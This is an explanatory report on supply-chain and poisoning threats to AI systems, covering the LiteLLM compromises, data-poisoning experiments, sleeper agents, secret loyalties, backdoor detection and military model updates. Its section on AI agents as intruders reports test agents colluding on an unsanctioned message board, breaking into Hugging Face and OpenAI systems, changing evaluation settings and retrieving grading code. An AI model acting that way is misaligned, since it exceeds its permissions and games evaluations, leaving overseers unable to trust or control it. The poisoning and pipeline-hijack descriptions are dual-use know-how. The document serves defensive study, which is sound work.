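### Machines that an update misses

No update reaches every machine at once. Some machines are switched off or out of contact. Others run a software version the update does not fit. CrowdStrike (2024) sent its faulty file only to Windows machines running version 7.11 or later of its software, and the CCleaner backdoor did not affect users of the ordinary 64-bit edition. Some machines get new software only when somebody installs it, as with the modified "1001" firmware that Russian drone units use.

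These limits multiply. If 90% of the navigation company's 10,000 vehicles are in contact, 80% run the right version and 95% install updates automatically, the update reaches 6,840 of them, assuming the three conditions are independent. They may not be, since a vehicle that is often out of contact is also likely to have an old version.

An intruder who can wait will reach more vehicles, because vehicles return to base, reconnect and install the current version. Keeping the payload dormant therefore helps with machines that are slow to update, as well as with staged releases. A payload that needs a live order still cannot act on a vehicle that is out of contact when the order is sent, but one triggered by a date can.

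The same obstacles also slow the repair. The free version of CCleaner could not update itself, so Avast had to ask users to install the clean version, and 730,000 people were still using the compromised version when Avast announced the incident. A vehicle updated once a year is unlikely to receive a malicious update, but one that does may keep it for a year.

How much the missed machines matter depends on what the intruder wants to do. Disabling 6,840 of 10,000 vehicles might be enough to win a battle, but an intruder who wanted to command the fleet would have to deal with the 3,160 still under their owner's control.

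## Intrusions into the software AI developers use

Intruders altered CCleaner, M.E.Doc and Orion, which were finished products, to reach the people who installed them. Someone who wants to change an AI model can start earlier, with the open-source programs that its developers use to collect data, run training and connect the model to users. In 2026, attackers took over two releases of one such program, LiteLLM. Both releases stole credentials, which is several steps away from changing a model.

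### How much outside code an AI system uses

Cesarano and Monperrus reached their figure of 11,508 packages by first listing the jobs an AI system needs software for, such as labelling data, coordinating a training run or answering users' requests. They used a language model to help find open-source candidates for each job, and kept a project only if a first-hand source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed that somebody used it in production. This left 48 projects. They then used package managers, which install a program along with everything it depends on, to list the other packages these projects need.

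The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Their direct and indirect dependencies add another 309 million lines, or nearly four for every line in the projects themselves. A developer who chose one of the projects probably never considered the ones it depends on. About 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to general infrastructure, such as tools for packaging programs or collecting logs. Data collection, training and serving all rely on this infrastructure, so an intruder there could reach all three.

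Perhaps no company runs this exact set, and one that uses fewer projects will have fewer dependencies. But the count is too low for the set the researchers chose, because they did not trace indirect dependencies for components written in C and C++.

Even a small risk per package adds up. Suppose that each package independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of a malicious release in a given year. The chance of at least one such release among 11,508 packages is then

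1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^11,508 ≈ 68%.

At a rate of one in 100,000, it is about 11%. Nobody knows the true rate, and a malicious release harms only developers who install it before someone withdraws it.

### PyTorch and Hugging Face

An early case involved PyTorch, one of the main programs for training neural networks. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as a component that PyTorch's nightly test versions normally got from the project's own server. The installer gave priority to the copy on PyPI, so people who installed a nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December could get the malicious package, which copied login keys and other files from their machines. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected. Anyone could have registered the name on PyPI, so the attacker did not need to break into anything or win anyone's trust.

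Model files can also carry malicious code. In February 2024 researchers disclosed that about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, would run such code on any machine that loaded them. This is possible because a common format for saving Python data stores instructions for rebuilding the data, which run when the file is loaded and can call other functions. Newer formats avoid this by storing little besides the model's weights.

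The malicious files endangered the computer that loaded them, but the weights inside could have been ordinary. A model with a trained-in backdoor may behave unsafely even if its file is safe to load. A scanner that looks for executable code can find the malicious files but not the backdoor. Developers also have little to check a downloaded model against. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study which found that records of how Hugging Face models were made are often incomplete and rarely signed.

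### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program use more than 100 AI models through a single interface. Many organisations run it as a gateway between their own software and model providers, so it often holds access keys for several of them.

The attackers, a group known as TeamPCP, got in through Trivy, a scanner developers use to look for security flaws. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the group changed version labels in a Trivy repository on 19 March to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's release process did not fix which version of Trivy to use, so it ran the malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the process shared one environment, which also contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. Trivy could therefore read these credentials, although it did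 not require them to run.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that they apparently uploaded these directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process, and that the project's source code repository was never compromised. Cesarano and Monperrus write instead that the legitimate build system produced the malicious release. The company's account is the more direct evidence. Either way, users saw new versions under the package's usual name on PyPI, published with the project's real credentials.

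The malware collected cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's. In the first version, the malicious code was part of the gateway. The second version followed 13 minutes later, according to the security company Integrity360. It added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run on a machine where LiteLLM was installed but not in use.

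This addition also exposed the attack. The malware launched a new copy of Python, which ran the file again and launched another, until one user's machine ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. As with the slow logins that led Freund to the XZ backdoor, a user happened to investigate a symptom of the attackers' mistake. Integrity360 reports that the attackers then flooded the public discussion with automated messages and used a maintainer's hijacked account to close it as "not planned".

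LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. This is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, which puts the discovery 69 minutes after the first upload, unless PyPI had an earlier warning or the later time refers to when the finding became public. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed its package during a period of more than five hours to check their systems.

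Even 40 minutes may have been enough to reach many organisations, because automated builds download packages at all hours. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines were exposed. These figures are reconstructions, not counts of confirmed victims. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the program with everything it needs, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

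PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the exploited Trivy dependency exposed a publishing token and that malicious versions of a second package, telnyx, appeared. Australian police later charged two men alleged to be members of TeamPCP.

### Mercor and its AI clients

One victim of the March attack was Mercor, which recruits experts who help train leading AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor confirmed to Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise, and The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* cites the same statement. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of the campaign.

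The size of the theft is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a user database, recorded interviews and identity documents. SANS also relays a report that the intruders entered with a compromised credential for Mercor's VPN. This could be consistent with Mercor's statement if the LiteLLM malware stole that credential, but neither source establishes that it did.

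No first-hand source confirms that the attack reached Mercor's AI clients. Fortune mentions reports that the intruders might have obtained some customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, but describes those reports as unconfirmed. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) states that the breach exposed AI training information and led Meta to halt its work with Mercor. However, that page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and carries a warning not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

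If the datasets were stolen as reported, the copying itself would not have changed the originals. But someone who could edit a supplier's answers or ratings before delivery could poison a client's training data without entering the client's network. There is no evidence that the Mercor intruders did this.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its release process, began signing its container images and started replacing long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. These measures would have made it harder to repeat the attack with a stolen publishing credential. In October, an attacker took a different approach and got LiteLLM's own release process to publish malware.

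*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote and proposed changes to code. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

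On 10 October, four and a half months later, the attacker used that key to enter the platform. The agents needed access to GitHub to propose their changes, and the company had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The token allowed the attacker to change every repository. GitHub did not require a second proof of identity, because the token counted as having passed that check. The attacker then used LiteLLM's automated workflows to extract two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records of the workflow runs within minutes.

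The attacker next set out to make the release process fetch its source code from another repository. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malicious copy was in an account called "Berri-AI", while the genuine account is "BerriAI". The attacker first tried to get the change approved in the normal way. This failed because few people had the right to approve it, so the attacker used the owner's token to override the restriction.

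Normally, an engineer had to start a release, and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could release a new version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway, and they think the attacker used two identities to attract less attention in the logs. A two-person rule gives little protection if one intruder can control both accounts, or if a single account can remove the rule.

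LiteLLM wrote in *What we are changing after October 21* (2026) that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A customer who checked where the release came from would have correctly found that it came from LiteLLM. SUNSPOT had replaced one source file during SolarWinds' build, whereas this attacker replaced the source of the entire program. A provenance attestation might have exposed the switch, but only if it recorded which repository the pipeline took the code from and somebody noticed the extra hyphen.

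Reading the published source might not have revealed the malware. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious files were in the ready-to-install packages, while the source archive had only an altered configuration file. In the XZ case, by contrast, the extra script was in the source archive.

The release contained two malicious programs. The first stole cloud credentials, private keys, browser data and login files for AI development tools. Where it found a LiteLLM gateway, it also stole the gateway's stored credentials and model settings. The second checked every hour for new instructions and ran whatever code the attacker supplied. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware used Python's startup feature, as in March,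 so it ran even if nobody opened LiteLLM.

PyPI published the version at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and the container images followed six minutes later. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM's staff did not learn of it until shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, an hour and 43 minutes after the version was published. The images stayed up for another 57 minutes, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to them.

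By then the package had been downloaded about 49,000 times, according to a count by the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). One machine can download a package repeatedly, so the number of victims may be much smaller. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz thought this fitted a known kind of fraud in which criminals run AI services at their victims' expense. When Martin wrote, on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

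The attack also shows a risk of giving AI agents access to source code. The agents on LiteLLM's experimental platform only needed to propose changes for people to review. But the platform's token allowed anyone who held it to rewrite everything the company published, which made the platform as sensitive as the release system.

### AI agents as the intruders

The intruders in both LiteLLM attacks were presumably people, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be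 learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

Some agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 19 July five agents, building on the work of others, ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot".

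Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing an evaluation threshold can change which checkpoint a developer releases, even if the training data and procedure stay the same. An intruder who controlled the evaluations could therefore get a faulty or poisoned checkpoint approved without changing its weights. The five agents changed settings, but their known actions do not establish that OpenAI released a model it would otherwise have rejected.

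The incident makes it less safe to assume that an intruder in a training pipeline is a person from outside. AI developers already let agents write code and run experiments, so an agent may start with the kind of access that Jia Tan spent two years earning. Agents may also ease the shortage of skilled labour that probably limited the SolarWinds intruders, since several hundred agents can work on different targets at once.

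But the agents apparently wanted only to learn how a test was scored, which is very different from wanting to control what a future model will do. METR's findings also cover only one group of agents in one evaluation. A person who captured a pipeline to gain command of armed machines would need a plan that lasted beyond the test, through release and into use. Still, the agents did show that many copies of a system can cooperate on an intrusion that their developer had not authorised.

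### From stolen credentials to altered weights

No public evidence shows that anyone has used these routes to secretly change a deployed model's weights. The LiteLLM attackers ran code on machines close to AI systems and stole credentials from those machines, and OpenAI's agents changed how the company tested models. To alter a deployed model, an intruder would need more access than either group is known to have used.

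The intruder would first have to reach the computers or storage that hold the developer's training data, training code or checkpoints. Stolen cloud credentials might provide access, but many of these credentials will belong to a test account or an unrelated website, and the intruder may have to try them to find out. Jensen and Wang report that the October attacker, once inside LiteLLM's other systems, mainly looked for keys to AI providers' services. Such a key usually lets its holder send requests to a model and run up a bill, but gives no access to the weights.

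The intruder would also need permission to change what is stored there, because read access alone is enough to steal a model but not to alter the developer's copy. An intruder with write access could replace a finished checkpoint with an altered one, but making the altered one would require a copy of the weights and enough computing power to retrain them. Comparing hashes could still reveal the swap.

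An intruder who changed the training data or code instead would leave the computationally intensive work to the developer's computers. The developer would approve and sign the result, as SolarWinds did with Orion, and comparing hashes or repeating the run would not expose the change. But the intruder would have less control over the outcome, and the altered behaviour would have to survive the rest of the training.

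The altered model must pass its evaluations, and a person or automated system must then sign and deploy it. The number of separate intrusions this takes depends on the developer. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that a single automated system may build programs, export checkpoints and deploy them to servers, in which case one powerful credential could be enough. LiteLLM's owner token was such a credential, although it controlled a software package rather than a model. If different people and credentials protect each stage, the intruder has to get past all of them or find an account that can override them.

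Changing what users receive from a model can be easier than changing the model. An intruder who controls a gateway like LiteLLM could send requests to a different model or edit the answers on their way back. The October malware could read a gateway's settings and run new code, so the attacker may have been able to do this, but no published account describes this happening. Such an attack would affect a drone that asks a remote model for decisions through the gateway, but not one that carries its model on board, unless the gateway was also part of the system that trained or updated that model.

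The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none has occurred when the target is a model rather than an ordinary package. Outsiders found both malicious LiteLLM releases within hours because anyone could download and examine them. Only the developer's staff can examine a checkpoint in private storage, and they may have no reason to suspect it while the model performs well.

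## Changing a model through its training

FireEye's investigators found the malicious code in the Orion update by taking the update apart. A poisoned AI model contains no such code, because its file is a list of billions of weights. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that a learned change may be spread across many of these weights and affect behaviour beyond the examples that taught it. No single weight encodes an instruction such as "spare this vehicle". McDanel notes in *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) that specialists can analyse a compiled program for malicious behaviour, but he considered direct inspection of a large model's weights infeasible.

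The file can also be genuine, since a developer that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the result as its own. At SolarWinds, an independent build from the source repository would have differed from the shipped product, but a poisoned model is the correct result of its training data, so the only thing wrong with the file is how the model behaves.

### Poisoned data or a swapped checkpoint

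Poisoning public data requires the least access, because anyone can publish a web page or a code repository. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which one outside security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, put text into public repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of a typical pre-training dataset.

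However, an outsider has little control over whether planted text survives filtering and later training. They can at least test a public chatbot to see whether the attack worked, but they could not test a model that runs only on military vehicles.

Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, but it influences the finished model's behavior more directly. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning the web. The theft at Mercor showed that intruders can reach such a supplier.

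Swapping a checkpoint takes the most access, but the intruder knows what the substitute does because it reaches users without further training. Forethought, a think tank, suspects in its research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that leading AI companies do not reliably prevent such swaps. If they don't, it argues, a swap would probably be the easiest way to get a disloyal model into use. Forethought calls the note rough and offers no evidence about any particular company's security.

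A swap is also the easiest of these attacks to expose, because comparing hashes reveals it unless the intruder can also change the record of what the developer approved.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, such as 0.1%, to poison it. Larger models train on more data, so this implied they were harder to poison. Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other bodies tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch.

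The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran each setup three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 runs.

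The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it) ),

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

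With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not succeed. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and the increase was over 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in all, while the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the smallest model on its standard dataset, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times the share for the largest model, but the effect was about the same. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. The amount of Wikipedia text that an attacker could supposedly alter is about 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

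The team found the same pattern with other behaviours. They taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning experiments, they taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, but the rate varied between runs and the team could not explain why.

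The experiment does not establish that 250 documents could make a model loyal to someone. The team chose gibberish as the backdoor's output because they could measure it during pre-training, and the model had only to learn to produce nonsense after one phrase. In a vehicle, such a backdoor would be a way to disable the machine. A loyal model would have to recognise many different situations in which it could help its principal, the person or body whose interests it serves, and choose a useful action in each. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned data. They also did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the post-training used for real products, and their largest model was small compared with today's leading systems.

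The extra difficulty may be modest, because a capable model already knows who a well-known politician is, what he wants and how a devoted supporter might help him. But an attacker would still have to make the model act on that knowledge in situations the poisoned data never covered, without making it behave oddly where its developers would notice.

### Sleeper agents

The question of whether a backdoor survives later training became prominent in January 2024, when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained backdoors into language models and found that the backdoors could survive safety training, the post-training meant to stop a model from doing harm. Training the models against examples of their own bad behaviour could teach them to hide it rather than give it up. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but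 that Hubinger's team had not planted them during pre-training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that a simple probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, could detect when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave. Nobody yet knows how well such probes would work on a model trained to resist them. The sleeper agents also had fixed triggers and behaviour, and much of the concern has since moved to models with more freedom to choose when and how they act.

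### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a principal without operators, auditors or users knowing. This definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which gives hostile states and executives at AI companies as examples of principals. Kwon and colleagues place such models on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains. One is how widely the loyalty activates, from responding to a single trigger to constantly judging the situation. The other is how freely the model chooses its actions, from one fixed response to anything it thinks would help the principal.

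| Type of model | When it activates | What it does | Publicly known examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | On one phrase or signal | One fixed behaviour | Many |
| Systematic bias | In most conversations on a subject | Slants its answers | Yes, in experiments |
| Narrow secret loyalty | In one kind of situation | One kind of help for the principal | Yes, in small models |
| Loyal agent with a password | On one phrase or signal | Whatever it thinks would help | None known |
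| Scheming loyal agent | Whenever it thinks that acting would help | Whatever it thinks would help | None known |

A scheming agent pursues a hidden goal while pretending to share its developers' goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that AI models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf. That may no longer hold, given how OpenAI's test agents worked together in their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. But an agent that can scheme doesn't necessarily have a loyalty that someone planted. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page about two mentors at a research training programme, lists a question for future projects about how broad a loyalty researchers can build.

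For armed machines, the most relevant loyalty would be a readiness to obey the principal over the rightful commander. The model would need a way to recognise the principal, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes this as a weakness, since defenders could pose as the principal and watch how the model responds. The XZ backdoor accepted only commands signed with a particular private key. By contrast, a model that recognises its principal by a phrase or writing style might obey an impostor, which both defenders and the principal's rivals could exploit.

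A model can also appear loyal to someone without an attacker's involvement. The same essay mentions that Grok, xAI's chatbot, looked up Elon Musk's views before giving an answer, and suggests that training may have produced this behaviour by accident. Evidence that a model favours its maker's chief executive therefore does not by itself show that he arranged it.

### Searching for a hidden behaviour

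IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. The programme concentrated on cases where the defender has the model but not its training data, as is usual for an organisation that buys a model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, presents the results.

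The teams developed two main methods for detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison. It is much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are harder to find among so many weights. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

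Neither method can clearly show that a model was sabotaged, because models also pick up faulty shortcuts by themselves. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural" Trojans and warn that attackers can exploit them just like planted ones. An investigator who finds a strange trigger may therefore have found an ordinary flaw. Removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is also an unsolved problem, and defenders cannot be sure that a repaired model is clean.

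For large language models, Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A rough calculation shows why. If a trigger consists of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

possible triggers. A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about four years, and this leaves out triggers that depend on the subject or the course of a conversation. A model whose loyalty depends on its own judgement may have no fixed trigger to find.

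These results suggest that a small image-recognition model on a drone would be easier to check than a large language model that plans the drone's missions. But Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for images often failed on language, and that the teams needed a lot of work to adapt their methods to each new kind of model.

Defenders do better when they can see how the developer trained the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues describe blind audits in which one team trained a model to have a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. Auditors identified the goal after finding the training data that had planted it, and tools for examining the model's internal activity also helped. Asking the model about its goals did not work. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), black-box audits of models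 with narrow loyalties largely failed, but inspecting the training data revealed poisoned examples.

So an army that buys a finished model may struggle to detect tampering, even with capable testers. The data and records that would help most are the developer's, and they are useful only if the developer kept them and the people in charge of them are honest.

Testing may also become less reliable as models improve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, says that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. It also says that standard alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

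### Insiders and executives

Someone who already works for the developer may not need to break into anything. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, names company leaders and states as the main threats. Senior executives and technical leads can access the training computers, use versions of the models without the usual safety training, and bypass security and monitoring. The post predicts that their jobs will be among the last that AI takes over, and that several states will have secret insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI systems do most AI research.

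No executive or employee is publicly known to have planted a loyalty in a deployed model. The worry rests on the access these people already have and on predictions about what some of them might want. An executive's authority resembles the owner token at LiteLLM, which let its holder override the approval rules. An executive may also be able to choose who audits a model and what the auditors can see.

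The post nevertheless argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident in training. Auditors can test for loyalty to particular people because the number of likely candidates is limited. The post estimates about 25, or 500 to 2,000 including everyone with access to the training systems. A conspirator at one company is also unlikely to have compromised its competitors, so models from different companies could check each other's work. And a company that catches the culprit can dismiss them and retrain the model, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next run.

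*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* adds that the attacker has to interfere with training from outside, which can leave traces in logs and data. The threat of punishment may also deter people, though it cannot deter a training process. The attacker also needs training to produce exactly the loyalty they want, which is a version of the problem AI developers have with their own models. But the essay gives a reason to doubt that defence is easier overall. Unlike an accident, a human attacker can study the defenders' tests and adapt to them.

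Most of these advantages shrink if the attacker runs the company. Logs are of little use if the suspect decides who may read them, and the threat of dismissal will not deter someone whom nobody can dismiss. Cross-checking requires a competitor with a model of similar ability, but according to the LessWrong post itself, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest. The case that defence is easier is therefore much stronger for attacks by a junior employee or contractor than for attacks by a chief executive.

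### Passing a behaviour to the next model

A planted behaviour normally reaches only the model that learned it and any later versions that start from its weights. It could spread further if that model helps train its successor. Developers already rely heavily on their models for such work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and AI agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Models also help produce training data and grade other models' answers during training.

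People check very little of this activity directly. Anthropic's automated monitors, which are themselves AI systems, review transcripts of AI activity and flag roughly 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those flagged, which is about one in every one to two million of all transcripts. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, although Pistillo and colleagues think companies may soon start to delegate these as well.

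They are mainly concerned about models that become misaligned by accident. Such a model could influence the training of its successor or sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem, and the successor could then do the same. A model with a planted loyalty would have the same opportunities. Forethought describes a scenario in which a loyal model does almost all of a company's AI research and passes its loyalty to every later model, until the company's systems are powerful enough to seize power for the principal. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI agents to develop their own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

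The obvious precedent is Thompson's compiler, which put its backdoor into every new compiler it built, even from clean source code. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) demonstrates a complete version of the attack on a real Linux distribution, using a different build tool. Two recent experiments with AI resemble parts of the attack.

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, studied coding agents that test themselves and then rewrite their own instructions and tools. The researchers supplied poisoned tests, and in some cases later versions of the agents wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks. The fault often persisted through further rounds of improvement with clean tests. But the attack was much less dependable than Thompson's. It failed with many of the flaws and models they tried, and it worked on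 one of the three agents only after they had changed that agent's instructions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that in one run the fault disappeared after further rounds with tests that explicitly penalised it.

Only the text and code around the model changed, not the agents' weights, so an investigator could read the harmful instructions. That would be impossible if the behaviour were in the weights.

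Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, did study weights. They trained a small language model to prefer owls and then created a line of ten successors, each of which learned from data that its predecessor had generated. None of that data mentioned owls. The first model named an owl every time the researchers asked it to choose an animal. The first successor did so 55.6% of the time and the tenth 21.1%, while the original model, which had no such training, never did in 300 answers. From the first successor to the tenth, the preference kept an average of

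(21.1 / 55.6)^(1/9) ≈ 0.90

of its strength at each step, so it lost about a tenth per generation. The loss slowed towards the end, and the researchers could not tell whether the preference would eventually vanish or settle at a low level.

The preference could also be present without showing in a model's answers. Without the standard instructions that had accompanied the training, the tenth successors never named an owl, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. A tester who saw only those answers would have concluded that the preference was gone.

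This is still far from a loyalty that spreads by itself. The researchers tested only a harmless preference. They picked two of their three lines of models partly because the first model in each produced plenty of usable training data, so the rates may not be typical. Every successor started as a fresh copy of the same original model. Earlier single-step experiments found that a trait passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points, though other researchers have since reported transfer between different types of model. A company that pre-trains each new generation from scratch might therefore unintentionally stop such a trait from passing on.

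More importantly, the owl-loving models took no deliberate action to pass on their preference. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly each time, but a preference that leaks through generated data weakens with each generation. A loyal model working as an AI researcher might be able to restore the loyalty to full strength in every generation, but only by taking actions that monitors and colleagues could notice.

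A compromised model is in some ways harder to defend against than a malicious compiler. Rewriting a program could defeat Thompson's compiler, but a capable model could identify the purpose of rewritten training code and adapt to it. A second, independent compiler can expose a malicious one, but a second training run can't provide the same check. Comparing the code that several models write for the same task, as McDanel suggests, might reveal a model that often writes insecure code, but probably not one that behaves normally until it has a chance to influence its successor.

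No public experiment has tested the central step, in which a model with a planted loyalty helps train a new model and deliberately passes that loyalty on despite the developer's checks.

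## How autonomous military and police systems are updated

A poisoned model can affect a drone only after somebody installs it there. Armed forces rarely publish how they retrain their machines or who approves the result. The US Navy's mine-hunting drones are a partial exception, because the companies that help update them advertise their role.

### Project AMMO

The Navy searches for mines with uncrewed underwater vehicles that scan the seabed with sonar. A recognition model picks out possible mines, and sailors review the images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that this system had mostly replaced the slow work of telling explosives from fish traps by eye, and that missions needed 10 fewer sailors and took two days less. But a model that works over sand may do badly over rock or debris, and enemies change their mines, so the models need updating. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit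 (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) to make those updates faster.

Captain Jon Haase, who managed the Navy's programme for these vehicles, described how the Navy updates their recognition models in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'*. Staff store and label the data the vehicles record, developers use it to build new models, and the Navy puts those models back into the vehicles. He added that the Navy would need registries to track which model suits which waters.

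Labelling needs as much protection as the later steps, because someone who labels a mine as a fish trap trains the next model to ignore it. An enemy can also influence the data without hacking anything. The Navy retrains on what its vehicles find, so an enemy who lays mines supplies some of the examples and could add misleading objects, although a careful labeller might recognise them.

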